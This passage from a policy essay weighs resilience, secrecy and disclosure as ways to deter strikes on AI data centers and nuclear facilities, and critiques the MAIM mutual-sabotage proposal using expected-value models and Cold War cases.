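Mueller also points out disadvantages. The owner pays for most defenses in advance, even if no attack comes, and duplicate facilities and tight security can slow its own AI work. An AI program also has many parts, so an attacker can look for a weak one. Finally, showing that an attack would probably fail only deters an attacker if attacking is expensive. For example, if a cyberattack costs 0.1 units, where one unit is the value of a one-year delay, and has a 5 percent chance of causing a three-year delay, its expected benefit is 0.15 units. The attack is worth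 making despite a 95 percent chance of failure. Showing that an attack would probably fail is therefore more useful against missiles than against cheap, repeatable hacking.

### AGI Rideout

Mueller later helped develop a resilience-based strategy for the United States. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous when states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster during the race, however AI develops, and keep its options open afterwards. It isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

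The strategy is to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attacks are less attractive and disrupt technological progress less, and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In terms of the rule, the first part reduces the delay a rival could expect from attacking the United States. The second part could make the United States less likely to attack. If the United States can counter a rival's new weapons, it has less to fear from the rival getting AGI first, so delaying the rival's program by a year is worth less. This effect depends on the United States developing countermeasures quickly enough.

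A blog review, No News Is Not Good News' *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives a more detailed second-hand description of the strategy. According to the review, it includes hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel, plus a new intelligence center to monitor rivals' AI and a new agency to speed up the American response. The reviewer doubts that all this would be "relatively low-cost", as its proponents apparently claim. The doubt is reasonable, since Mueller himself wrote a year earlier that many defenses are expensive and could slow AI progress. The reviewer also objects that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, surviving the transition might only postpone a state's decline. Protecting data centers wouldn't prevent that decline unless the state could also keep up.

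Frelinger and Mueller's summary of the strategy calls for resilience but doesn't mention disclosure. The blog review says they expect "resilience signaling" to reduce rivals' fears, which implies that rivals would notice at least some of the measures. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller recommended minimizing "apparent vulnerabilities", and thought this would be easier for the United States because its AI ecosystem is already large and diverse. Rivals can already see much of that size and diversity, but they can't easily see whether the government has compute in reserve or how quickly a company could move its work after an attack. The United States would have to reveal that kind of resilience for it to deter anyone.

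### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr, who had earlier criticized MAIM with two RAND colleagues, proposes a broader strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Under this strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to sabotage each other's AI programs. Superintelligence here means AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people or dramatically better.

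Mazarr would have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about AI progress abroad, and keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. His main proposal is to build resilience, both in the AI ecosystem and in the rest of society. For the AI ecosystem, he suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities, defending them against physical and virtual attacks, and adding redundancy. For the rest of society, he suggests better cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, training for the public and plans for working with damaged systems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for preparing society, but as a way to gain more from AI than competitors do, despite recurring accidents.

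Mazarr expects stability mainly because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually, in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to appear, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. Neither country would then face a single moment when the other was about to gain complete dominance. He adds that officials and experts in both countries seem to see the competition this way now. If he is right, a year's delay has little value to an attacker, and even modest resilience would make a strike not worth launching.

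This also means that Mazarr's argument depends more on gradual progress than on resilience. If leaders believed that a rival was about to make a sudden leap, they would value delaying it much more, and the same data centers and promises might no longer deter them. Mazarr acknowledges that such a belief could tempt a government to attack even if the belief were mistaken. He hopes that confidence in each side's resilience, along with better intelligence and assurances, would prevent this.

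Mazarr compares the result to the Cold War, when each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The comparison only partly fits, since data centers can't be used to retaliate. He partly addresses this by calling for the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", but that adds deterrence by punishment to a strategy based mainly on denial.

Mazarr wants the United States to disclose more about its intentions than about its facilities. It would be open about its military posture and its promise not to attack, while hiding parts of its AI infrastructure. These aims are compatible, since a government can publish its doctrine without revealing where its facilities are. But he also wants each side to be confident that it wouldn't be vulnerable to the other, and the United States to learn as much as it can about China's program. The better American intelligence becomes, the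 less China can rely on concealment, and the more it would need other kinds of resilience to feel safe.

### Attackers who want only a short delay

An attacker may only want to delay its rival until its own project is finished or a crisis has passed. Suppose it needs six months of delay, values them at 2 units and gains nothing from any further delay. If the program has one known site and the attacker has a 0.9 chance of destroying it, the attacker can expect to gain 1.8 units and lose 1.5 by attacking. The attack is worthwhile whether the owner needs three years to rebuild or only seven months, so showing that it can rebuild quickly won't deter the attacker.

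A hidden spare site would still help. If the attacker knows of two sites and has an even chance of finding a third, the attack is worth only about 0.73 units. But this assumes the third site can take over immediately. If the owner needs six months to move the work there, the attacker gets the delay it wanted without destroying the third site. To deter this attacker, the owner would have to show that the spare site is already running or could start within weeks.

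For AI, the delay could be fairly short even after a large attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models strikes on compute and estimates that they would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the estimated delay is never more than three years. The defender can recover much of the lost time by taking over the surviving chips and giving most of them to its leading AI company. In one scenario with strikes on both data centers and chip factories, this nearly cancels the effect of the attack. The estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and software progress, but they suggest that strikes on compute alone would postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it.

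An attacker might still think a short delay worthwhile. According to the same analysis, China would seriously consider missile strikes on American data centers only if it believed that the United States was about to reach superintelligence and would use it to overpower China, and that China could bear the retaliation. A government that believed this would value even one extra year very highly. The governments most likely to consider an attack are therefore also the hardest to deter by showing that the delay would be short.

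Resilience may still deter a desperate rival by making an effective attack larger and riskier. The analysis estimates that an effective campaign against compute would involve at least several dozen targets, and notes that a strike on a handful would be easier to present as a limited action. If an owner can show that destroying a few large data centers would achieve nothing, the attacker has only the larger campaign left. That is a more plausible way to deter a desperate rival than trying to convince it that a year doesn't matter.

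### Attackers with domestic or symbolic aims

Some attackers would gain from an attack even if it didn't delay the program at all. A leader might want to satisfy public demands for revenge, look strong at home or humiliate a rival by hitting a famous building. If B is the value of these benefits, the attacker gains by striking when

v × q × R + B > C

In the example with a hidden third site, the expected delay was worth 1.09 units to the attacker and the attack cost 1.5. If B, the benefit of attacking apart from delay, is 0.5, the total benefit is 1.59, which exceeds the cost. If B alone is greater than the cost, C, the attacker will strike however resilient the program is.

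Iran's attack on the Amazon data centers shows that compute can become a target for reasons unrelated to delaying an AI program. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack in February 2026, and it also struck US military bases and other civilian infrastructure, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the strikes by saying that the data centers supported American military and intelligence networks. The attack may therefore have had both a military and a symbolic purpose, and evidence that Amazon could train AI models elsewhere would not have removed either motive. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as possible targets and threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets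 for cyber operations*. Iran did not carry out that threat.

Mueller makes a similar point about a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to put pressure on that country or weaken its economy. Spare capacity would reduce the damage and might make the target less useful for coercion. It would do less against an attacker that wanted pictures of a burning data center, because the building would still burn even if there were a duplicate elsewhere. Air defenses that stop the attack before it reaches the building would be more useful against such an attacker, though they don't always prevent damage. In Bahrain, debris from a drone that had already been brought down hit the third Amazon data center.

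## The case for keeping resilience secret

A government that reveals a spare plant gives its enemies information they can use to attack the plant. They may learn where to look, what kind of weapon they need and how long they have before the program becomes harder to stop. This information helps them immediately, but the disclosure deters them only if they believe it and decide that an attack isn't worthwhile.

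In the earlier example, the attacker had a 0.5 chance of finding the hidden third site. It expected an attack to delay the program by 1.09 years, and needed a delay of more than 1.5 years to justify attacking. Suppose the owner's disclosure prompts the attacker to assign more satellites and agents to the search, and its chance of finding the site rises to 0.7. The expected delay is now 1.53 years, so it attacks, with a 51 percent chance of stopping the program. If it had never heard of the third site, it would also have attacked, but the program would have survived.

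Details about a plant's protection also help an attacker. If a visitor learns how much rock covers a hall, the attacker's engineers know how deep their next bomb must go. If an official boasts that a second plant will open next spring, the attacker knows it has to strike before then.

### Green and Long's two conditions

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied the same choice for weapons and intelligence methods. They call a capability clandestine if an enemy who learned about it could ruin it, usually by repairing the weakness it exploits. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy hears about it, with a way of disabling missiles by hacking, which may not.

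The owner of a clandestine capability has to choose between political gain and military usefulness. If it keeps the capability secret, the rival doesn't take it into account. If it demonstrates the capability, the rival may find a countermeasure that removes both the military advantage and the deterrent. If it only claims to have the capability, the rival probably won't believe it.

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival's ability to develop countermeasures is in doubt. A state with several ways to do the same job can lose one and still do the job. If the rival would need many years to respond, the state keeps its advantage for most of that time.

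Green and Long's 2017 article describes a clear case for secrecy and a clear case for disclosure. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States kept the program secret because it had no substitute and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

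A hidden centrifuge plant resembles a clandestine capability because it may lose all its protection once the attacker knows where it is. A plant under a mountain is more like a tank, since the rock still protects it after its location is known.

### Evidence from the hunt for Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their theory on the American effort to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Long described the case in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published their article. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at finding these submarines. It believed that their movements would give it a warning of major war that it could hardly get any other way. It also expected that the Soviet Union, once it understood the problem, could solve it fairly easily, for example by making its submarines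 quieter. Neither condition for revealing the capability held, and the United States protected the secret tightly.

A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy revealed to the Soviet Union that the United States could track its submarines. The Soviet Union then built missiles with much longer ranges, which allowed its submarines to stay close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

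By the 1980s, American officials were much more open about having recovered it, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if it knew a lot about how the Americans found them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial capability, and to show them that it was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

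The evidence that exposure did damage is stronger than the evidence that publicity helped. After the Walker leak, the Soviet Union changed its missiles and its patrol areas, though the leak may not have been the only cause. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that longer-range missiles made it possible to patrol near home, which also suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defense.

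The effect of the later publicity is harder to identify. In June 1985, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Soviet Union had been working on quieter submarines for about ten years and was keeping its newest ones in protected Arctic and Pacific waters. The Soviet Union had therefore begun responding before US officials became so open. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, noted that US officials had often said the Soviet Union expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines. If those officials were right, the publicity confirmed what Soviet leaders already believed.

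The case is also only an indirect guide to revealing resilience. The United States wanted to influence what a rival built, and it did so by advertising its ability to attack, whereas a spare centrifuge plant's owner reveals that it could survive an attack in order to deter one.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to the theory in the same journal. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), their exchange with Green and Long, concerns technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. A rival that learns about a capability may copy it instead of countering it. Green and Long's two conditions don't cover this risk, so a capability could meet both and still be unwise to reveal. Copying is less of a problem for resilience. If a rival copies the owner's tunnels, its own program becomes harder to bomb, but the owner's is as safe as before. Details of the machines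 inside the tunnels are more sensitive, since a good centrifuge design could help other countries enrich uranium.

### Disclosure that provokes a response

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) examines how states reveal capabilities to influence a rival's decisions, including its spending. According to Mahnken, the decision to reveal a capability depends partly on how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly and cheaply the rival can counter it, and how soon the owner can make its next move.

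His main example is the stealth aircraft, which is hard to detect by radar. The American press reported on the research in 1975, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, partly because the Carter administration wanted to deflect criticism for canceling another bomber and because the program would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Pentagon still concealed the aircraft itself, the F-117, until November 1988, five years after it entered service.

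The Soviet Union therefore knew for years that stealth existed without knowing enough to defeat it. According to Green and Long, the United States also seems to have given the Soviets misleading technical information, and in 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. But Soviet leaders responded. Mahnken reports that they increased the air defense budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service.

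This was a success for the United States, because the Soviet economy was weak and money spent on radars couldn't pay for offensive weapons. But the owner of a threatened program wants the attacker to give up, not to spend more. If a small state shows the United States a deeply buried plant, the United States can afford to develop a better bomb. China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so Mahnken thinks provoking China to spend money will work only if responding costs it far more than the disclosure costs the United States.

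### Waiting until a crisis

A state could keep its spare sites secret in peacetime and reveal them only when an attack seemed likely. The attacker would then have little time to find them or build new weapons.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen (2024) used a mathematical model to examine when it would be rational to reveal a secret military capability in a crisis. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are long-term rivals, and each sees the other's gain as its own loss. Neither knows the other's full strength or resolve, so they may end up in a war that both would have avoided with better information.

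In the model, revealing makes sense in three situations. A state that is much stronger than its rival realizes can reveal a new weapon instead of using force. When the two sides are about equally strong, a defender can reveal one to make a reckless rival reconsider. And a state that looks weak because its weapons have performed badly in another war can reveal better ones. The rival has to notice the display and understand it, so Jensen recommends combining it with diplomacy and studying how the rival's leaders make decisions.

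A small state with a hidden plant doesn't fit these situations very well when the potential attacker is a superpower. It comes closest to the state that looks weak, because if its air defenses had just failed in another war, it might want to show that its program could survive without them.

Kevin Lewis of RAND was more pessimistic in *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989), a study for the US Air Force. He argued that revealing a capability in a crisis would seldom, if ever, be worthwhile. Technical experts might be impressed, but their message could be weakened or distorted before it reached the leaders who decide on war. Those leaders might also feel they had no choice politically. Even if they backed down, the rivalry would continue and they would work on countermeasures. Long likewise warned that a rival could repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute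 two years later.

None of this is strong evidence about what happens in real crises. Jensen's conclusions follow from the assumptions of a model, which the study illustrates with hypothetical confrontations over Taiwan and the South China Sea, while Lewis was reasoning from general principles. Jensen also sees a pause for negotiation as a gain, while Long thinks gaining a couple of years usually doesn't justify losing a capability. That much time might still be well worth the loss to a state that needs only one more year to finish a bomb.

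### The bluffing problem

A tour of one centrifuge hall, like Hecker's in 2010, can't settle whether another exists, because a state could give the same tour whether it had one hall or two. A state with no spare also has a good reason to imply that it has one, because it would suffer most from an attack.

States have staged misleading displays before. Mahnken describes how the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers over a 1955 parade in a way that made the fleet look much larger. In 1983 and 1984, the United States tested a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. The first three interceptors missed. For the fourth test, officials illuminated the target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors could find it more easily, then announced a success. The tests were part of a wider effort to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defenses. The Defense Department ended the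 deception partly because American technology would have looked less impressive if the Soviet Union had discovered it.

An attacker that knows about such tricks should increase its estimate only modestly after a display. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the owner has a hidden second plant. It also thinks that a state with a second plant would stage a display with probability 0.8, and a state without one would do so with probability 0.3. Out of 100 such states, 40 have a second plant and 32 of those stage a display. The other 60 have no second plant, but 18 of them stage a display anyway. The attacker therefore sees 50 displays, of which 32 come from states with a second plant. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

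P(second plant | display) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.64

The display has raised the attacker's estimate that the unseen site exists from 40 to 64 percent. That may not be enough to deter an attack, because the attacker in the earlier example gave up only if its estimate was at least 70 percent.

Green and Long's first condition helps explain why the attacker's estimate rises. A state with a spare plant risks less by exposing one than a state with a single plant, which would risk its whole program. If both were equally willing to stage a display, the attacker would learn nothing from it and its estimate would stay at 0.4.

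A display is more convincing if a state with only one plant would find it very hard or impossible to stage. To raise the attacker's estimate to 0.9, the owner would need a display that only about 6 percent of such states would attempt. For example, it could let two groups of visitors watch centrifuges running in two halls at the same time, since the same machines can't be in both. To keep the second hall's location secret, it would have to take one group there without revealing the route.

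The owner could also let outsiders measure how much uranium it had enriched in a year. By Hecker's estimate, the plant he saw could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, so 80 kilograms made in one year would suggest another plant. The outsiders would have to rule out that some of the uranium had been bought or made earlier, and showing them that much bomb material could make the program seem more dangerous. AI developers face a similar problem when they want to prove that they have spare chips or copies of a model's weights at distant sites.

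### What to reveal about a centrifuge plant

Green and Long's conditions favor revealing some facts about a plant and concealing others. The table below applies the conditions to a state that fears an air strike.

| What the owner reveals | Can the owner replace what it might lose? | How quickly can the attacker respond? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a plant in an ordinary building | Only if it has spare plants or can build new ones | Within days, by aiming existing bombs at it | Conceal, unless there are spares |
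| Location and depth of a deeply buried plant | Slowly, because tunnels take years to dig | Over years, if it needs a new kind of bomb | Reveal, if existing bombs can't reach it |
| Existence of a second plant, without its location | Yes, if it can build a third | Unpredictably, because it has to search | Reveal, if the attacker will believe it |
| Ability to make centrifuges | Yes, if many people and workshops have the skills | Slowly, through sanctions or sabotage | Reveal, unless it greatly increases the attacker's fear |

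A state that depends on imported parts does poorly on the first condition. If it can't replace the parts, it may be unable to rebuild a plant it has exposed if that plant is attacked. North Korea was probably in this position in 2010.

The second condition is weakest for an ordinary building. An attacker who learns the address needs no new technology, and the owner can restore the protection only by moving the machines.

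### The middle course: revealing that spares exist but not where

Secrecy undermines deterrence. As George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, put it, "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a program that a government keeps secret. The Soviet Union, for example, didn't disclose for some time that it had Perimetr, a system similar to the automatic doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Lewis adds that the better a state hides its strength, the more its rival may overestimate its chances of winning.

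Silence can even make a program look weaker than it is. In the Bayesian example, 50 of the 100 states stage no display, and only 8 of those have a second plant. An attacker that sees no display should lower its estimate of the chance that a state has a second plant from 0.4 to 0.16. An attacker that expects states with spare plants to advertise them will assume that a quiet state has none.

Secrecy also makes a program more expensive and harder to run. Mahnken says it added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the American B-2 stealth bomber. He also says the French army developed an early machine gun so secretly in the 1860s that it had little chance to work out how to use it before war came in 1870. The staff of a secret spare plant might be similarly unprepared if they had never practiced taking over the work. Secrets are also harder to keep now that companies sell satellite images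 and almost everyone carries a camera. Chapman (2025) warns in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?* that newer arms companies may be weakening deterrence by sharing too much information.

A state can avoid some of these problems by revealing that it has spare sites but not where they are. Holmes recommends the same approach for weapons, where a state shows what its forces can do but hides the technical details. The United States did something similar with stealth. It also disclosed that it had a secret group of surveillance satellites, partly to deter attacks on its other satellites.

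Occasional surprises may also make a rival more cautious. Lewis thought that enemy planners who had been wrong a few times would worry more about what else they had missed. Hecker's suspicion that North Korea had another plant fits this reasoning. But Lewis warned that if a state staged too many surprises, its rival might come to dismiss it as a habitual schemer.

Bluffing remains a problem, because the less a state reveals about a second plant, the more easily a state without one can make the same claim. The attacker may also find the site. The Soviet Union didn't announce where its missile submarines were, but the Los Angeles Times reported that American submarines often followed within 200 yards of them. In another article, Long and Green concluded that the United States had also developed substantial abilities to track mobile missiles on land. A state that reveals it has a hidden plant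 should therefore expect a search, and it will need hardening or the ability to rebuild in case the search succeeds.

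## The case for staying open to sabotage

Protecting a program takes away a rival's means of stopping it, and a rival that fears the program may find that intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore leave the most ambitious AI projects open to sabotage.

### How mutual vulnerability would restrain a race

They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and could then dominate every other state. If a state built superintelligence and lost control of it, it would endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case, however peaceful the builder claimed to be.

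*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals could sabotage leading AI projects. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Sabotage would escalate in steps, up to threats against targets unrelated to AI, and each step would give the builder a chance to back down before the next.

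A short formula describes the builder's decision. Let G be the value of dominance to the builder, s the chance that sabotage stops the attempt, and K what the attempt costs. The builder gains by trying when

(1 − s) × G > K

Suppose dominance in AI is worth 100 units to a builder, and attempting to achieve it costs 10. The attempt isn't worthwhile if rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If the builder hardens its data centers and that chance falls to 50%, the attempt has an expected value of 50 units, five times its cost. MAIM is therefore a kind of deterrence by denial, because it deters the builder by making the attempt likely to fail.

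Hendrycks and colleagues believe states are already approaching this situation, and they say they aren't advocating attacks. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear which responses would follow which provocations, put large data centers far from cities, give rivals some view of what happens inside, and refrain from hardening AI programs against sabotage.

### Why hardening and hiding both count as defection

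In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against nuclear missiles. A superpower that could shield its cities might have believed that it could strike first and survive the response. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar danger in fortified data centers, which would let a state pursue dominance without fear of interference. They propose that states formally agree not to build such centers. They also worry that even a rumor of hardening might lead a rival to act before the work is finished.

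On this view, a state that reveals an AI project nobody can stop is defecting, which means breaking an arrangement that depends on everyone's restraint. Better evidence makes the defection worse. From evidence that an attack would fail, the rival also learns that it has lost its main way of preventing the outcome it fears most. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its project, ignored demands for transparency and negotiation, and carried on despite early sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Their example combines several kinds of behavior. A state that hardened its data centers but let inspectors in would look less threatening, though its rivals would still lose the ability to act on what the inspectors found.

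Hiding a project is defection too, because rivals must be able to see a project to stop it. A secret project causes no alarm while the secret holds, which makes hiding more tempting than open fortification. But discovery is dangerous, because the rival would learn about the project and the deception at the same time and might suspect further sites, as Hecker did after seeing one centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. The rival might also have very little time to respond if the project was nearly finished.

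A program complies fully only if it is both visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks applies the same idea to computer security in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He wants AI companies to protect themselves well against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, which is level 3 or 4 on a common security scale. He considers level 5, protection against the most capable states, extremely difficult and much less important.

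### Whether sabotage would be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, tested the proposal against established theories of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the threshold that triggers a response. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threat must also be credible, which requires the capability and the will to carry it out. The threatened loss must outweigh what the other state would gain, and that state must be responsive to losses and gains.

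MIRI doubts that sabotage would be effective. Developers monitor a model closely during training, so they would have a good chance of noticing interference and could then return to the last good version. Sabotage of the hardware would probably miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it, though the analyst acknowledged that the sample was small.

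RAND researchers raised a similar objection within days of MAIM's publication. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined whether MAIM could work and how it would affect stability. One of its conclusions, as Mazarr later summarized it, was that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

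Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are poorly protected and that fixing all the weaknesses would take a lot of time and money. This is consistent with MIRI's point, because a project can be easy to disrupt but still very hard to end. A rival might keep a project from finishing for years by disrupting it repeatedly, but it would have to keep finding new weaknesses as the developers fixed the old ones.

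The more the builder wants to succeed, the more delay it takes to deter the attempt. If dominance is worth 1,000 units instead of 100, and the attempt still costs 10, sabotage has to succeed 99 percent of the time to make the attempt unattractive. MIRI makes this argument without numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting power over everyone else, and a state that believes them has a very strong motive to risk sabotage.

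The rival could compensate by threatening harm beyond the AI project. In the original example, with a prize of 100 units and a 0.6 chance of successful sabotage, the attempt is worth 40 units, or 30 after subtracting the 10 units spent on it. The rival would have to threaten another 30 units of harm to make the attempt unattractive. MIRI points out that this would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

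Rehman and colleagues also noted that a state that halts its own AI program loses essentially as much as one whose program rivals destroy, so it might prefer to keep going and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still be useful if a state races anyway, because sabotage and the threat of more would force the state to spend on protection and could steer it away from the most dangerous methods. This reply is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim than the original, which was that no power would dare to attempt an outright grab for dominance.

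### Red lines that rivals can see

Hendrycks and Khoja say the most dangerous method is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. They propose making this a red line, and say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were doing it.

MIRI thinks this line comes too late. A recursion might proceed too quickly for a foreign government to notice and respond, and developers could approach it gradually, without taking any single step that justified an attack. The work that leads to it also looks like ordinary work. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, and can improve the model further after training in ways that even the company didn't foresee.

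A rival would also have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing another nation's progress will be harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat.

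Hendrycks and Khoja have three answers. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. States can also agree on earlier lines as their inspections improve. And a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

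The last answer is only partly convincing. Everyone knows that a cyberattack on a power grid is a hostile act, even if nobody knows how severe it would have to be to draw retaliation. But companies train better AI models all the time, usually to sell them. A vague threat can make a government cautious about an unusual act, but may just confuse it when the activity is routine.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in large data centers. Other states can monitor these more easily than they can monitor research. But the aim would then be to prevent anyone from developing advanced AI, and the world would wait longer for its benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep developing AI under mutual restraint, so MIRI's solution would change the purpose of their proposal.

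### Escalation

Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. As Mazarr explains, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to hurry, and the side behind would have a reason to attack early.

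The sabotage itself could also lead to a much larger war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles whose launch the United States would recognize as non-nuclear.

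Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because governments that fear a rival's project will spy on it and prepare to disrupt it. They argue that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would at least make those governments' behavior more predictable. They also reject the RAND group's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the saboteur is defending itself against an aggressor that seeks total dominance.

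This argument is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for creating the danger, but it is a weaker argument for staying vulnerable. If rivals are likely to attempt sabotage whatever happens, a state might reasonably decide to make its data centers as hard to sabotage as possible. Anyone who recommends vulnerability also has to show that hardening would make an attack more likely or more destructive, by enough to outweigh the protection it gives.

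### MAIM as description and as advice

Delaney separates two claims that other critics had found mixed together. The descriptive claim is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any country from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that this is the safest of the likely paths, so people should try to bring it about.

He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, and breaks the descriptive claim into three premises. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

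0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

A reader who commented on the review counted low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks and gave 90, 95 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 60 percent. The same reader thought China would be much more reluctant to launch direct strikes. None of these estimates is based on a record of similar cases, and the gap between 25 and 60 percent shows how much the answer depends on judgment and on what counts as sabotage.

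According to Delaney, whether MAIM is good advice also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China. Someone who thinks developers need a long pause might be more willing to risk war to get it than someone who thinks war would be the greater disaster.

Delaney gives opposite practical advice depending on which strategy readers prefer. For MAIM, he suggests remote data centers, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and security below level 5, so that rivals could see more of each other's projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. For an American race, he suggests hardening data centers, learning to train models across many sites, and committing to severe retaliation, while reassuring China that the United States won't try to crush it. Better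 ways to verify agreements would help with either strategy.

Wildeford and Delaney had already outlined the second approach, adding that the United States could make its own progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

### How well the ABM comparison fits

The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but both superpowers could still protect their second-strike forces. The table compares that arrangement with MAIM.

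| | Nuclear deterrence under the ABM Treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What stays exposed | Cities | Ambitious AI projects |
| What the owner fears | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage |
| When the response comes | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What upsets the arrangement | Shielding cities | Hardening or hiding projects |

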